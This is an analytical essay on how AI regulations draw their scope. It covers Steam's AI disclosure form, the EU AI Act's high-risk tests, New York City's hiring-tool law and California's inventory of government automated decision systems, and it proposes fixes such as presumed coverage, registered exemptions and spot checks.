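An earlier version of Valve's *Content Survey* covered any content developers created with AI tools, including code, art and sound. Such broad wording raised the same problem of scope as a broad statute. PC Gamer's *Steam updates AI disclosure form* cites a colleague's earlier question about whether a developer had to disclose a few lines of AI-written code, or a spreadsheet someone in marketing made with ChatGPT.

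Valve narrowed Steam's AI disclosure form in January 2026. GosuGamers' *Steam revises AI policy while keeping generative content disclosure intact* quotes the new text, which says that efficiency gains from AI-powered development tools are "not the focus of this section". The section focuses on content that "ships with your game, and is consumed by players", such as artwork, sound, narrative and localisation. Video Games Chronicle's *Valve has ‘significantly’ rewritten Steam’s rules* reports that code helpers no longer require disclosure. Valve's documentation still used this test in November 2026, according to The Dispute Index's *Tim Sweeney criticizes Steam's AI disclosure labels for games* (2026). On 3 November, Valve added that its reviewers check AI disclosures before a game's release.

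Ordinary upscaling probably needs no disclosure, though Valve's form does not mention it. The form also covers "live-generated" content, which PC Gamer describes as anything that AI systems create while the game is running. Read literally, that includes upscaled pixels and generated frames. But the developer must also explain what prevents the AI from producing illegal content, which makes little sense for an upscaler and is better suited to a character who talks freely with players. The examples of artwork and narrative also suggest that the form is not meant to cover upscaling.

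DLSS 5 is harder to exclude. Players see the lighting and faces it produces while the game is running, so it affects the artwork they consume. A studio could reply that the artwork is its own and that DLSS 5 is an optional setting on the customer's computer. The wording supports either reading, much as the EU's test of substantial alteration does.

Tim Sweeney, the chief executive of Epic Games, which runs a rival store, argues that an AI label makes no sense because nearly all future games will involve AI, and that it makes success harder for developers. The Dispute Index reports that the composer Joris de Man replied that gamers have a right to know. Sweeney's objection would be strong if Steam counted upscaling, because the label would then appear on hundreds of games that have little else in common. It is weaker if the form covers only content that players see and hear, since a customer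 may reasonably care whether an actor or a machine voiced the main character. Valve could make the form clearer by asking separately whether AI changes characters' appearance during play, and by stating that ordinary upscaling and frame generation do not count.

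## How the EU decides which AI systems are high-risk

A broad definition of AI includes many harmless systems, so the EU AI Act uses a second test to identify the dangerous ones. How well the Act works depends on how accurate that test is. Suppose companies sell 10,000 AI systems in the EU, and 1,000 of them could seriously harm someone. If the test finds 90% of the dangerous systems and wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones, the high-risk duties cover 900 dangerous systems and 450 harmless ones, but not the other 100 dangerous systems. A narrower test might wrongly flag only 2% of the harmless systems but find only 80% of the dangerous ones. The duties would then cover 270 fewer harmless systems and 100 fewer dangerous ones.

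The actual share of AI systems in each risk category is uncertain. The European Commission says on its overview page that most AI systems pose limited to no risk, but it gives no percentage.

Under Article 6 of the Act, an AI system can be high-risk because of its role in a regulated product, such as a lift or a medical device, or because its provider intends it for a use that the Act lists, such as screening CVs. The Act required the European Commission to publish guidelines on Article 6 by 2 February 2026. The Commission published drafts on 19 May and does not appear to have adopted a final version by early December. The drafts are not binding, and the part on products was published before the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) amended Article 6 in July.

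### Regulated products

Annex I of the Act lists EU product laws rather than individual products. These laws cover toys, lifts, pressure equipment, medical devices, cars and many other goods. Under Article 6(1), AI in such a product is high-risk if it meets two conditions:

1. The AI system is itself a product under one of these laws, or its provider intends it as a safety component of such a product.
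2. The law requires a third-party conformity assessment, in which an outside body checks the product before sale.

The second condition leaves out simpler products that manufacturers may check themselves. However, some laws let a manufacturer skip the outside check only if it follows official technical standards. In its draft, the European Commission counts products under these laws as meeting the condition, so an AI safety component in a toy can be high-risk even if the toymaker follows the standards and does its own check. The July amendments confirm that using high-risk AI does not by itself oblige the toymaker to hire an outside body.

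The European Union also added Article 6(1c), under which an outside assessment no longer counts toward classifying a system as high-risk if the law requires the assessment only for reasons unrelated to health and safety. For example, an assessment doesn't count if a wireless product needs it only because its transmitter might interfere with other radio signals.

Many AI features in regulated products do not meet the first condition. The European Commission gives the example of AI that recommends music in a connected toy. The AI has no safety purpose, and a poor recommendation would not injure anyone.

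### The 2026 change to "safety component"

Under the original Article 3(14), a component qualified as a safety component if it "fulfils a safety function", or if its failure or malfunction "endangers the health and safety of persons or property". The Act did not define "safety function", so a manufacturer could reasonably wonder whether anything that helped a dangerous machine run smoothly had one.

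The European Union kept both tests and added an explanation of the first. A component now has a safety function if the provider intends it "to prevent or mitigate risks" to people's health and safety or to property. A new Article 6(1a) excludes AI used only for non-safety aspects of user assistance, performance optimisation, service efficiency, automation, convenience or quality control. Recital 7 adds that a component does not have a safety function just because it is inside a regulated product.

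The argument for the change is legal certainty. The old definition was unclear, as the EU conceded, so a cautious company might have paid for documentation and testing that a harmless feature did not need.

The amendment narrows the category less than Article 6(1a) suggests, because Article 6(1b) overrides it. An AI system is still a safety component if its failure would endanger health and safety, whatever its purpose. The European Commission had interpreted the old wording in much the same way in a draft two months earlier, so the July amendment mainly gave this interpretation the force of law. The draft describes AI that makes a household gas appliance burn fuel more efficiently. Efficiency is not a safety function, but the AI counts as a safety component if a malfunction could cause a fire or produce carbon monoxide. AI that only plans heating times around a family's habits does not qualify,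 since a mistake would lead to a cold room or a higher bill.

The new text is less clear about damage to property, because Article 3(14) still mentions property but Article 6(1b) refers only to health and safety. For example, an energy-saving feature might turn off a boiler during a frost while the owners are on holiday, and burst pipes might ruin the house. Read literally, Article 6(1a) excludes the feature and Article 6(1b) does not reverse that exclusion. A court could still find that preventing frost damage is a safety-related task, because recital 7 also mentions property.

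The amended definition applies throughout the Act, so it also affects AI in critical infrastructure, such as road traffic and the water supply, where the list of high-risk uses relies on the same term.

### A saw with two AI features

A factory saw might have two learned models. One uses a camera to detect a hand near the blade and stops the motor. The other learns when workers usually make cuts and saves electricity in between. In this example, the law requires an outside assessment of this type of saw.

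The hand detector is a safety component because its purpose is to prevent injuries. The European Commission gives a very similar example of a vision system that detects a person in a robot's work area and triggers a safe stop. The manufacturer could not avoid this classification by advertising the detector as a way to reduce downtime, because a failure would still endanger the worker.

Saving energy is not a safety function, so the second model's status depends on what happens when it makes a mistake, and that depends on how the engineers designed the saw.

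| Design of the energy saver | Effect of a wrong prediction | Is it a safety component? |
|---|---|---|
| It reduces standby power, and only a worker can start the blade | The worker waits a few seconds, or the saw wastes electricity | No |
| It starts the blade when it expects the next cut | The blade may start while a worker is clearing away wood | Yes |
| It turns off the camera between cuts | The hand detector may be off when the blade is moving | Yes |

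The provider decides what a feature is for but has less control over the failure test, because the European Commission treats the system's architecture and possible failures as the main evidence. The Commission also requires the danger to be more than theoretical. A manufacturer must therefore analyse how its energy saver could fail before relying on the exclusion. This reduces the savings from the amendment, although a saw manufacturer should do that analysis anyway.

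### Machinery under its own rules

Even the hand detector will not be directly subject to most of the AI Act's high-risk requirements, because the European Union moved machinery from Section A of Annex I to Section B. The requirements apply directly to high-risk AI in Section A products, such as medical devices. For Section B products, Article 6(1) still determines which systems are high-risk, but most of the duties come from the product's own law, which for machinery is the Machinery Regulation.

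The Commission must now add requirements for high-risk AI to that regulation, and they must apply by 2 August 2028. The requirements must reflect the AI Act's rules on matters such as data quality, human oversight, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents, and must provide a level of protection consistent with the Act.

Supporters of the move want to spare manufacturers two overlapping sets of rules. Recital 42 of the amending regulation says the two laws might overlap, but recital 37 says the AI Act's requirements complement product laws "without duplicating them". Both can be true if the overlap is mostly in paperwork, such as two risk files for one saw. But the original Act already let manufacturers combine such files, so the move may bring machinery makers little extra benefit.

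The move could also leave the hand detector with neither the AI Act's main requirements nor their replacements if the Commission misses the 2028 deadline. The Commission has already missed its deadline for the guidelines on Article 6.

The factory that uses the saw may also have fewer duties, because the list of provisions that the new rules must reflect omits Article 26, which sets out what deployers of high-risk AI must do. Read literally, the Act's limits on Section B products apply only to high-risk AI. Oddly, this means the duty to support AI literacy among staff covers the harmless energy saver but not the hand detector.

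Other industries may get smaller concessions. By 2 August 2027, the Commission must identify where Section A product laws already protect people at least as well as particular AI Act requirements, and it can then limit those requirements.

### Listed uses

Annex III contains the uses that make an AI system high-risk regardless of any product law. The European Commission groups them into eight areas:

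- biometrics
- critical infrastructure
- education and vocational training
- employment
- essential private and public services and benefits
- law enforcement
- migration, asylum and border control
- justice and democratic processes.

Only specific uses within these areas count. For example, the list includes AI that scores a person's creditworthiness but not AI that only assesses companies. The European Commission would exclude AI used for a company loan even if the loan depends on the owner's creditworthiness, because the company is the main beneficiary.

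The same technology can be high-risk or not, depending on how it is used. At an automated border gate, a camera compares a traveller's face with the photograph stored in the passport. The Commission treats this as verification, which is not high-risk. If the gate also compares the face with a database of criminals, the system is carrying out remote biometric identification, which is on the list of high-risk uses.

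A use stays on the high-risk list even when a human is involved, although human involvement can put a tool outside the rules in California or Colorado. The European Commission reasons that recruitment software has the same purpose whether or not a recruiter is involved. Human oversight is one of the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems.

The list has gaps. Under essential services, it covers public benefits, credit scores, life and health insurance, and emergency calls. It does not cover AI that helps a private landlord choose among tenants, unless the AI works by producing a credit score. Colorado's law does cover decisions about housing.

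The Commission can fill some of these gaps without new legislation. Article 7 (reproduced in Osborne Clarke's marked-up text) lets it add a use that is at least as risky as those already listed, but only within the eight areas. It could add tenant screening if housing counts as an essential private service. It can also remove uses that no longer pose significant risks. During the negotiations, the Council removed a proposal to let the Commission update the definition of AI, so the EU can correct the list of uses more easily than the definition.

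### The exemption in Article 6(3)

Some software in these areas only handles paperwork. Article 6(3) therefore exempts a listed system if its provider intends it for one of four kinds of task:

- **A narrow procedural task**, such as sorting school applications by the grade each child is applying for.
- **Improving completed human work**, such as flagging contradictions in a decision that an official has already written.
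- **Detecting patterns in past decisions**, such as a teacher's inconsistent marks, provided that nobody changes a mark without a proper human review.
- **Preparing for an assessment**, such as finding the relevant laws for an official who is about to decide on a benefit.

The European Commission wants providers to interpret these conditions narrowly, because they are exceptions to rules that protect fundamental rights. The distinctions can be subtle. In the Commission's example, visa software may file documents in fixed folders and mark exact duplicates, but it may not hide documents or label them "less useful". An official might never open a document with that label, so the label could affect the decision.

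A provider that meets one of the conditions does not have to prove separately that its system is safe. This makes the exemption easier to apply, but an exempt system can still pose some risk. For example, if the visa software files a bank statement under the wrong heading, an official may conclude that the applicant never sent one.

The exemption never applies to AI that profiles people. Profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their health, reliability or performance at work. Grouping people by age is not necessarily profiling, because it involves no judgement about them. The European Commission describes a tool that detects recruitment decisions that depart from a company's usual pattern. The tool could qualify for the exemption, but not if it also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics.

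A company might try to avoid the rules by splitting a CV-ranking tool into one part that extracts each applicant's work history, another that compares it with the job description, and a third that sorts the results. Under the draft, the three parts count as one system if their combined output materially influences a decision about a person. The same applies to AI agents that work together.

A provider that uses the exemption must document its reasoning before release. The European Commission says the document should describe the system's purpose, the listed use it falls under, the condition it meets and why it does not profile people. The provider must also enter the system in an EU database.

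In July, the European Union kept both duties but deleted two items from the information that providers must register. It described registration as crucial for supervision and public accountability. National authorities can ask for the full assessment, but Article 6 does not give that right to the people the system affects. If a university's software sorted a student's application incorrectly, the student could learn from the database that the software is exempt, but might not be able to check the provider's reasons.

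### The provider's stated purpose

Under the Act, both routes into the high-risk category depend partly on the system's intended purpose, as stated in the provider's instructions, sales materials and technical documents. Suppose a company builds two products on the same language model, one that corrects grammar and one that ranks job applicants. Only the ranking product is high-risk, even though a recruiter could paste CVs into the grammar checker and ask which is best.

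Providers therefore have a reason to add disclaimers, but the European Commission's draft limits their effect. If a provider presents its system as suitable for a wide range of uses and does not consistently exclude the high-risk ones, the Commission will treat those uses as part of the system's purpose, particularly if they are feasible and foreseeable. Excluding a high-risk use in the terms of service is also not enough if the provider's other material promotes it. For example, a term forbidding recruitment would not suffice if the company's website showed a manager using the product to shortlist applicants.

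This interpretation matters most for general chatbots. A chatbot might be high-risk even if its developer never mentions hiring, because employers could easily use it to compare CVs. The developer could object that the Act bases intended purpose on what the provider specifies, and defines foreseeable misuse separately as use outside that purpose. This objection is reasonable if the developer describes a limited set of uses, but much weaker if its advertising promises help with any task, which would include ranking applicants.

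A clear and consistent restriction shifts responsibility to a customer who ignores it. If an employer uses the grammar checker to rank applicants, it may have changed the product's intended purpose and taken on a provider's duties. The original company would normally have to share technical information with the employer, but Osborne Clarke's text of Article 25 removes that duty if the company clearly specified that nobody should turn its product into a high-risk system. The employer would then have to document and test a model it knows little about, so it would be better off buying a product designed for hiring.

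### Self-classification

Providers classify their own systems, which is a serious weakness of the EU's approach. A provider avoids most of the Act's costs if it decides that its product is not high-risk, so it has a financial reason to settle doubtful cases that way. Narrower wording gives honest companies more certainty, but it also makes it easier for dishonest ones to argue that their systems are not high-risk.

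The problem is probably smaller for products such as medical devices, because an outside body examining the device may question the manufacturer's view of its software. Among the listed uses, EU law currently provides for outside assessment only for biometrics. A company that sells CV-screening software therefore decides whether the software is high-risk and, if so, checks its compliance itself.

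National authorities are the main safeguard against misclassification. The European Commission notes that they can re-examine a system's classification, order the provider to comply, and fine a company that misclassified its product to avoid the rules. But some countries were slow to set up these authorities, which was one reason the EU postponed the duties for high-risk systems.

Authorities also need to know that a system exists. A provider that uses the Article 6(3) exemption must document its assessment under Article 6(4) and register the system in the database, but one that decides its product has no listed purpose doesn't have to do either. A company acting in bad faith would therefore have more reason to deny that its software is for hiring than to claim that it only does preparatory work. An authority might then learn of the software only through a complaint, but rejected applicants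 may not know which software the employer used.

Requiring official approval of every AI system before sale would solve this problem, but in the example of 10,000 systems, officials would have to examine 9,000 harmless ones. It would take less work to require a short public explanation from any provider who considers its product outside the list even though it could easily serve a listed use. Grammar checkers might need an exception, since almost any language model can compare two CVs and could therefore serve a listed use.

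The European Commission encourages deployers to look up exempt systems in the database before they buy. Once the duties for listed uses begin in December 2027, an employer that cannot find a new CV-ranking tool there has good reason to ask the seller why.

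## What happened when agencies and companies applied the definitions

The EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems have not started, so nobody can yet check how well companies classify their own products under it. Earlier evidence comes from New York City, where employers decide for themselves whether a law covers their hiring tools, and from California, where state agencies decide whether a law covers their software.

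### New York City's test for hiring tools

New York City began enforcing Local Law 144, which regulates automated employment decision tools, in July 2023. Employers use these tools to screen job applicants or assess staff for promotion. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the law covers any computational process derived from "machine learning, statistical modeling, data analytics, or artificial intelligence" that serves to "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making".

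An employer with such a tool must hire an independent auditor every year, publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates. The auditor compares how the tool treats people of different sexes, races and ethnicities, using the impact ratio. If a tool advances 50% of men and 40% of women, the impact ratio for women is 40/50 = 0.8. Under a long-standing rule of thumb in US employment law, a ratio below 0.8 is a sign of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool, although other anti-discrimination laws would still apply.

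The scope shrank twice. The first drafts covered most automated hiring tools, and legislators narrowed them late in the process, according to SHRM, an association of human resources professionals. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which enforces the law, then defined "substantially assist or replace" in its rules. A tool qualifies only if the employer does one of three things:

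- relies on the tool's score, ranking or other simplified output alone
- gives that output more weight than any other criterion
- uses the output to overrule a conclusion based on other factors, including human judgement.

Crowell & Moring's *New York City Delays Enforcement Date for AEDT Law* reports that the final rules also changed the definition of machine learning and the other listed methods. But the test of how much weight the software's output is given has caused more trouble, because that output can determine who gets a job even when it isn't given the most weight.

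Suppose an employer marks applicants out of 100 on three criteria, with 30% of the weight on a software score, 35% on an interview and 35% on a writing test. One applicant gets 90 from the software and 70 on each of the other two:

0.30 × 90 + 0.35 × 70 + 0.35 × 70 = 76

Another gets 30 from the software and 80 on the other two:

0.30 × 30 + 0.35 × 80 + 0.35 × 80 = 65

The first applicant gets the job because of the software's mark, even though that mark had the smallest weight and the second applicant did better on everything that people assessed. The employer could also deny that it overruled anyone, because a formula combined the three marks and nobody had reached an earlier conclusion. If the employer raised the software's weight to 36% and cut the other two to 32% each, the law would apply to the same product.

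*New York lawmakers aim to close loopholes*, by the law firm Fisher Phillips, explains that employers fall outside the law as long as human managers play the predominant role in decisions. Neither researchers nor applicants can see how much weight a manager gave to a score.

### The survey of 391 employers

Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, tested how much of the required information an ordinary applicant could find. They trained 155 Cornell University students to search as job seekers would, on employers' websites, LinkedIn and Indeed, for up to 30 minutes per employer. The students searched in October and November 2023, about four months after enforcement began. The researchers then checked the students' findings and wrote to employers to ask whether the search had missed anything.

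| Employers | Number | Published an audit | Published a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| With open jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Without open jobs in the city at the time | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| Total | 391 | 18 | 13 |

Only 11 employers published both an audit and a notice. The sample came mainly from companies that hire Cornell graduates, so it provides little evidence about restaurants or warehouses. The students also didn't submit applications, so they could not see notices that employers send only to applicants. The count of audits is therefore more reliable than the count of notices, because employers have to post audits publicly.

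It would be natural to conclude that about 95% of these employers broke the law, but Wright and colleagues explain why the figures cannot show this. They list seven possible reasons for a missing document. The employer may:

1. have no automated hiring tool
2. have one but not know about the law
3. have decided that its tool is out of scope
4. still be looking for an auditor
5. have an audit but prefer not to publish it
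6. send its notices by email or post
7. have put the documents somewhere hard to find.

An employer that has no tool, or that sends its notices by email as the law allows, has done nothing wrong. An employer that uses a covered tool without an audit, or hides the audit, is breaking the law. The third reason may or may not involve a violation, depending on whether the employer judged its own tool correctly. The public cannot tell the seven reasons apart, so it cannot know whether an employer is outside the law's scope or breaking it. The researchers call this "null compliance".

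The survey doesn't show how many employers use covered tools, so the compliance rate is unknown. The 14 published audits would mean that half of the covered employers complied if 28 of the 267 employers with jobs in the city used such tools, but only 10% if 140 did.

Of the 26 employers that replied, 23 said the law did not apply to them. They may all have been right, and companies that felt sure of their position may have been more willing to reply. Still, the replies show that employers commonly explain a missing audit by pointing to the law's scope clause. In some of the notices that students found, employers said they did not rely solely on automated tools. That alone does not exempt them, because the law also covers a tool that is given the most weight.

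### The Comptroller's audit

In a December 2025 audit, the New York State Comptroller called the DCWP's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 "ineffective". The auditors posed as members of the public and called 311, the city's information line, to complain about hiring tools. DLA Piper reports that 75% of these calls never reached the DCWP. The operator told one caller to send the complaint to the employer that had allegedly broken the law, according to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

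The Comptroller's staff also repeated a DCWP review of 32 companies. The DCWP had found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations. These concerned the quality of the bias audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and how companies had posted the results.

This comparison is strong evidence that the DCWP read the audits carelessly, but it provides almost no evidence about scope. All 32 companies had already published a bias audit, and neither review included the employers that matter most for the scope clause, those that published nothing. The 17 are also only potential violations, and because the DCWP declined to investigate them fully, it is unclear how many were actual violations.

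The DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. But problems with its complaint line made it unlikely to see such evidence, so the lack of complaints doesn't show how many employers are complying.

The DCWP accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to route complaints properly, consult the city's technology office, and use interviews and demonstrations of the tools. But it declined to research why it received so few complaints or to set up a process for finding violations that nobody had complained about. Those steps would have helped it find employers that wrongly consider themselves out of scope. Such employers send no notices, so they are the least likely to attract complaints.

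The DCWP may since have changed its position. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reported in November that a new commissioner, Sam Levine, had brought a more aggressive approach from the Federal Trade Commission. The department also has more money and staff, and a new division for research and data analysis. The law firm counts algorithmic decision-making among Levine's early priorities and advises companies to list their hiring tools. New York City Council's *A Local Law To conduct a study and publish a report* (2026) also requires a study of how such tools affect employees.

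### California's inventory, from none to six

California's definition is wider. Since 2023, state law has required an annual inventory of high-risk automated decision systems in state agencies. The California Department of Technology's *High-Risk Automated Decision System* (2025) reproduces the definition, which has two parts.

An automated decision system is a computational process derived from machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or AI. It must issue a simplified output, such as a score or recommendation, that helps or replaces human judgement and materially affects people. The definition excludes spam filters, firewalls, antivirus software, calculators and databases, among other things. A system is high-risk if it is used "to assist or replace human discretionary decisions" with a "legal or similarly significant effect". The law's examples are decisions that materially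 affect access to housing, education, employment, credit, health care and criminal justice.

Under this wording, a system only has to assist a decision, so giving its score less weight than an interview does not exempt it. But when the department asked 204 agencies about their systems in 2024, 198 replied and none reported a high-risk one.

Journalists quickly found reasons to doubt this. CalMatters (2025) reported that the corrections department scores most prisoners with algorithms, including COMPAS, when they enter and leave prison. The state had used COMPAS for at least a decade, according to KPBS's *California admits using high-risk AI* (2026). These scores guide prisoners' treatment and supervision, so they almost certainly assist significant decisions about criminal justice.

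The other example was the Employment Development Department, which pays unemployment benefits. Over the 2020 holidays it paused payments on 1.1 million claims after software from Thomson Reuters gave applicants fraud scores. The state later confirmed that about 600,000 of the claims, or 55%, were legitimate. This case is weaker evidence of a reporting failure than COMPAS, because agencies had to report only systems from the past year and the department would not tell CalMatters whether it still used the software.

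The state's chief technology officer, Jonathan Porat, said it was up to agencies to interpret the law. His department knew only what agencies reported. Even when it knew of a contract, it did not know whether the agency was using the software.

The California Department of Technology published the next inventory, *High-Risk Automated Decision System Inventory* (2026), in June 2026. It lists six high-risk systems in use, including the two that journalists had named.

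| System | Agency | What it helps to decide |
|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | Corrections | Which rehabilitation programmes a prisoner needs |
| California Static Risk Assessment | Corrections | Priority for education, access to re-entry programmes and the level of parole supervision |
| Parole violation tracking system | Corrections | The response to a parole violation, and whether to recommend ending parole |
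| Proctorio | State university | Whether a student may have cheated in an online exam |
| Turnitin's AI detector | State university | Whether AI may have written a student's essay |
| Thomson Reuters fraud detection | Employment Development | Which unemployment claimants must provide more information |

The inventory also includes a tool, still in development, for checking whether cannabis packaging appeals to children, and a chatbot that one university campus tried for reviewing job applications and then dropped.

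The definition was the same in both years, so its wording cannot explain the change from none to six. The technology department credits closer questioning of agencies, KPBS reports. That is probably part of the explanation, and press coverage may also have helped. But the follow-up interviews the department describes were with agencies that had reported a high-risk system. The department could use them to correct mistaken reports, but not to find systems at agencies that had answered "none". About 165 of the 175 agencies that returned a survey in the latest round appear never to have reported anything, so six is a minimum.

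The technology department may also have encouraged some omissions by stating that the law's six areas do not include others, such as tax-related systems. But the statute introduces the six areas with "including", which normally means they are examples. The Employment Development Department evidently read it that way, because it reported its fraud software under a category it added, unemployment insurance. A tax agency that relied on the technology department's statement could leave out software that chooses whom to audit, even if a wrong choice costs someone thousands of dollars.

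Once a system is on the list, outsiders can learn things about it that would otherwise stay hidden. For example, the Static Risk Assessment scores people from 1 to 5 to predict whether they will be arrested for a felony within three years of release. People who score 5 cannot join the state's community re-entry programmes. According to the inventory, the corrections department cannot change an automated score. A prisoner who thinks the score is wrong must appeal to the county that reported the criminal record, which helps if the record contains an error but not if the formula is unfair.

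The agencies wrote most of the entries, and the entries describe safeguards at much greater length than results. The entry for the fraud software lists false positives as something the agency measures but gives no rate, although claimants would most want to know how many legitimate claims the software stops. The law also doesn't cover courts, local governments or school districts, which make many similar decisions.

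At the start of 2026, it was also uncertain whether the original duty, which runs until 2029, would be extended. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 719 (Cabaldon)* (2026) analyses a bill that would extend it to 2032.

### New York's government inventories

New York's Comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, found in April 2025 that the state's technology office had no inventory of agencies' AI systems more than a year after issuing an AI policy. He called it a "major problem" that the policy "leaves agencies free" to decide what counts as responsible use, according to Bay News 9's *DiNapoli audit finds state agencies largely flying solo with AI* (2025).

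New York's guidelines clearly include facial recognition, but the state's Department of Motor Vehicles exempted its own facial recognition system from review, according to BABL AI's *DiNapoli Audit Warns of Gaps in AI Oversight Across New York State*. Clearer wording would not have helped, because nobody outside the department was checking whether it followed the guidelines.

New York City publishes an annual list of its agencies' algorithmic tools, and officials say the March 2026 edition was the longest so far. But the Comptroller found in a follow-up, which City & State (2026) covered in August, that the city still relied on agencies to report their own tools. So a longer list may mean that agencies are using more tools or reporting them more fully.

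### Evidence that laws covered too much

There is much less evidence of harm from definitions that are too broad. The clearest case is again California. Agencies there reported 15 systems, but seven did not belong in the 2026 inventory, and the agencies later withdrew them with the technology department's agreement, leaving eight. The seven included two tools for transport research, a cybersecurity service, software for analysing bills and a security camera system whose automated features were switched off.

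This is a high error rate, but the errors took little work to fix. An agency had to talk to the technology department, or at least reread the definition, and submit a corrected form. It did not have to do further work, such as testing a firewall for racial bias. If the law had attached heavy duties to each report, errors would have created more work, and agencies would have had more reason not to report.

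One of the withdrawals may have been a mistake. The state's Department of Health Care Access and Information said that its funding portal does not use machine learning, statistical modelling, AI or data analytics "in determining eligibility", and that the portal has no material effect on any person. If the second claim is wrong and people do depend on the portal's answers, the definition excludes a system that affects people, as it would exclude a scheme like Robodebt, which caused harm with a simple formula. The state published the agency's reasons, so readers can at least question the withdrawal.

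In New York City, Wright and colleagues found an employer that published a bias audit with a long disclaimer that Local Law 144 did not cover its tool, so it may have paid for an audit it didn't need. Other employers posted notices only to say that they did not use such tools. Needless documents make the useful ones harder to find. Only 31% of the records that students thought might be bias audits actually were. Local Law 144 caused only a little of this clutter, because the other records included privacy notices, diversity reports and pay audits, which companies publish for other reasons.

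The largest cost estimates concern a California bill, which did not pass, that would have required state agencies to assess the risks of algorithms that make consequential decisions. CalMatters reported that legislative staff expected this to cost hundreds of millions of dollars a year, with later costs in the billions. Even $200 million a year, spread over the six systems in the inventory, would be more than $33 million per system. Either the staff expected agencies to have far more systems than they have reported, or the estimates were much too high. The bill and the inventory defined these systems differently, but a source familiar with the estimates saw little difference between the two definitions.

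Regulators do not seem to have been overwhelmed by trivial cases either. The DCWP's problem was that it received hardly any complaints. One company told Wright and colleagues that it had stopped using automated tools for jobs in New York City to comply with the law. A business group could fairly call this a drawback of the law. The effect on applicants depends on whether the company's recruiters are less biased than its software, which nobody measured.

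### Scope and the other causes of weak enforcement

Hilke Schellmann, a journalist who wrote a book about hiring algorithms, told SHRM that Local Law 144 is "absolutely toothless" and blamed the wide discretion it gives employers. Discretion over scope is part of the problem, but the law has several other weaknesses that even a perfect definition would not have fixed.

The first was a lack of staff and knowledge. In *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga* (Mayuga, 2025), the DCWP's commissioner at the time told the city council that her agency lacked expertise in AI and discrimination and had received no new resources to make up for this. The city's technology office could have helped, but the DCWP hardly consulted it when reviewing audits.

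Relying on complaints made the problem worse. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)* page invites people to report an employer that used a tool without the required audit. But, as under Colorado's law, applicants who never received a notice may not know there is anything to report.

Penalties are also low for a large company, at $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. One violation lasting a full year would cost up to $547,500, although the law does not specify whether a violation means one tool, one applicant or one job advertisement. If an employer thought it had a 2% chance of paying that sum, the expected cost of ignoring the law would be about $11,000 a year.

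Publishing an audit can be risky because a ratio below 0.8 gives rejected applicants and federal regulators evidence for a discrimination case, which could cost far more than the city's fine. Only nine of the 386 ratios in the audits that Wright and colleagues collected were below 0.8. But auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market fall below that threshold. Some of these auditors had clients who paid for an audit of a covered tool and then chose not to publish it.

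Those clients knew that the law applied to them and decided it was safer to stay silent. A higher fine, or some legal protection for employers that publish honest results, might change that decision, but a clearer definition would not.

The evidence does not show how many silent employers were withholding an audit, how many had persuaded themselves that the law did not cover them, and how many had no tool. Still, the scope clause would limit even a well-funded regulator. To prove that the employer in the earlier example broke the law, an inspector would have to establish how much weight the software had in past decisions, using records that the employer may not have kept. If the regulator only had to prove that the employer used a scoring tool, it could often do so by asking the vendor.

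Agencies reported nothing for California's first inventory, even though its definition was broad and carried few duties. The main weakness there was that nobody checked the agencies' answers.

### Presumed coverage, registered exemptions and spot checks

Wright and colleagues would remove most of the employer's discretion. They suggest covering any system that turns job seekers' data into a simplified score or ranking, regardless of how it works or how the employer claims to use it. In the example with three criteria, the law would apply whether the software had 5%, 30% or 36% of the weight. Applicants assessed by the same tool at two employers would have the same protection at both.

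Under the present rules, an employer can avoid the law by relying less on software, which may be a change worth encouraging. Extending the law to every score would remove that incentive and require some employers to audit scores that nobody reads. A reasonable compromise is a presumption like the one in Colorado's draft rules, which an employer could rebut with its records. Bills in the New York State legislature would go further by covering tools that do not play the predominant role, and would let applicants sue both employers and the tools' developers, according to Fisher Phillips.

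A second option is to keep the exemption but make employers claim it openly, as the EU does for providers that rely on Article 6(3). An employer with a scoring tool it considered exempt would file the tool's name, the weight it gives the score and the reason the law does not apply. The 23 employers that told researchers they were exempt would have had to give their reasons. An employer with neither an audit nor a registered exemption would either have no scoring tool or be breaking the law, and a regulator could find out which by asking whether it uses one.

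California has tried something similar by publishing why agencies withdrew their seven systems. The reasons are only a few sentences long, but they show that the camera system was harmless and that the funding portal deserves another look. As with the EU's database, this works only if organisations come forward first, as these agencies did.

Only spot checks can find agencies that fail to report high-risk systems. California could choose 20 of the roughly 165 agencies that reported nothing, ask for their software contracts and interview the staff who use the products. If 16 of the 165 had left out a high-risk system, a random sample of 20 would have about an 89% chance of including at least one of them. If the checks found no omissions, the legislature would have some reason, which it lacks now, to believe the other agencies' answers.

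New York City could do the same with employers, starting from discrimination cases and vendors' customer lists, though its powers are less clear. Wright and colleagues wrote that Local Law 144 gives the DCWP no power to investigate proactively. Timko and Schmidt report that the Comptroller reached the opposite conclusion, finding that the law allows proactive enforcement but that the DCWP rarely attempts it. WilmerHale notes that the commissioner can issue subpoenas, but it is discussing the city's general consumer protection law. The city council could clarify the DCWP's powers with a short amendment.

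| Fix | What it changes | What it costs | Who can still avoid the law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presumed coverage | The employer has to prove that a score did not matter | More audits and notices, some for scores with little effect | Employers whose tools nobody knows about |
| Registered exemptions | Outsiders can see and challenge the reason for an exemption | A short form for each tool, and staff to read it | Employers that register nothing |
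| Spot checks | The regulator examines organisations that reported nothing | Inspectors, technical knowledge and legal powers | Employers outside the sample, at some risk |

New York City should change its definition before it sends out inspectors, who would otherwise have to argue with every company they visit about how much weight it gives a tool's output. California's definition is already broad, so the state would gain more from checking the agencies that reported having no systems covered by it.
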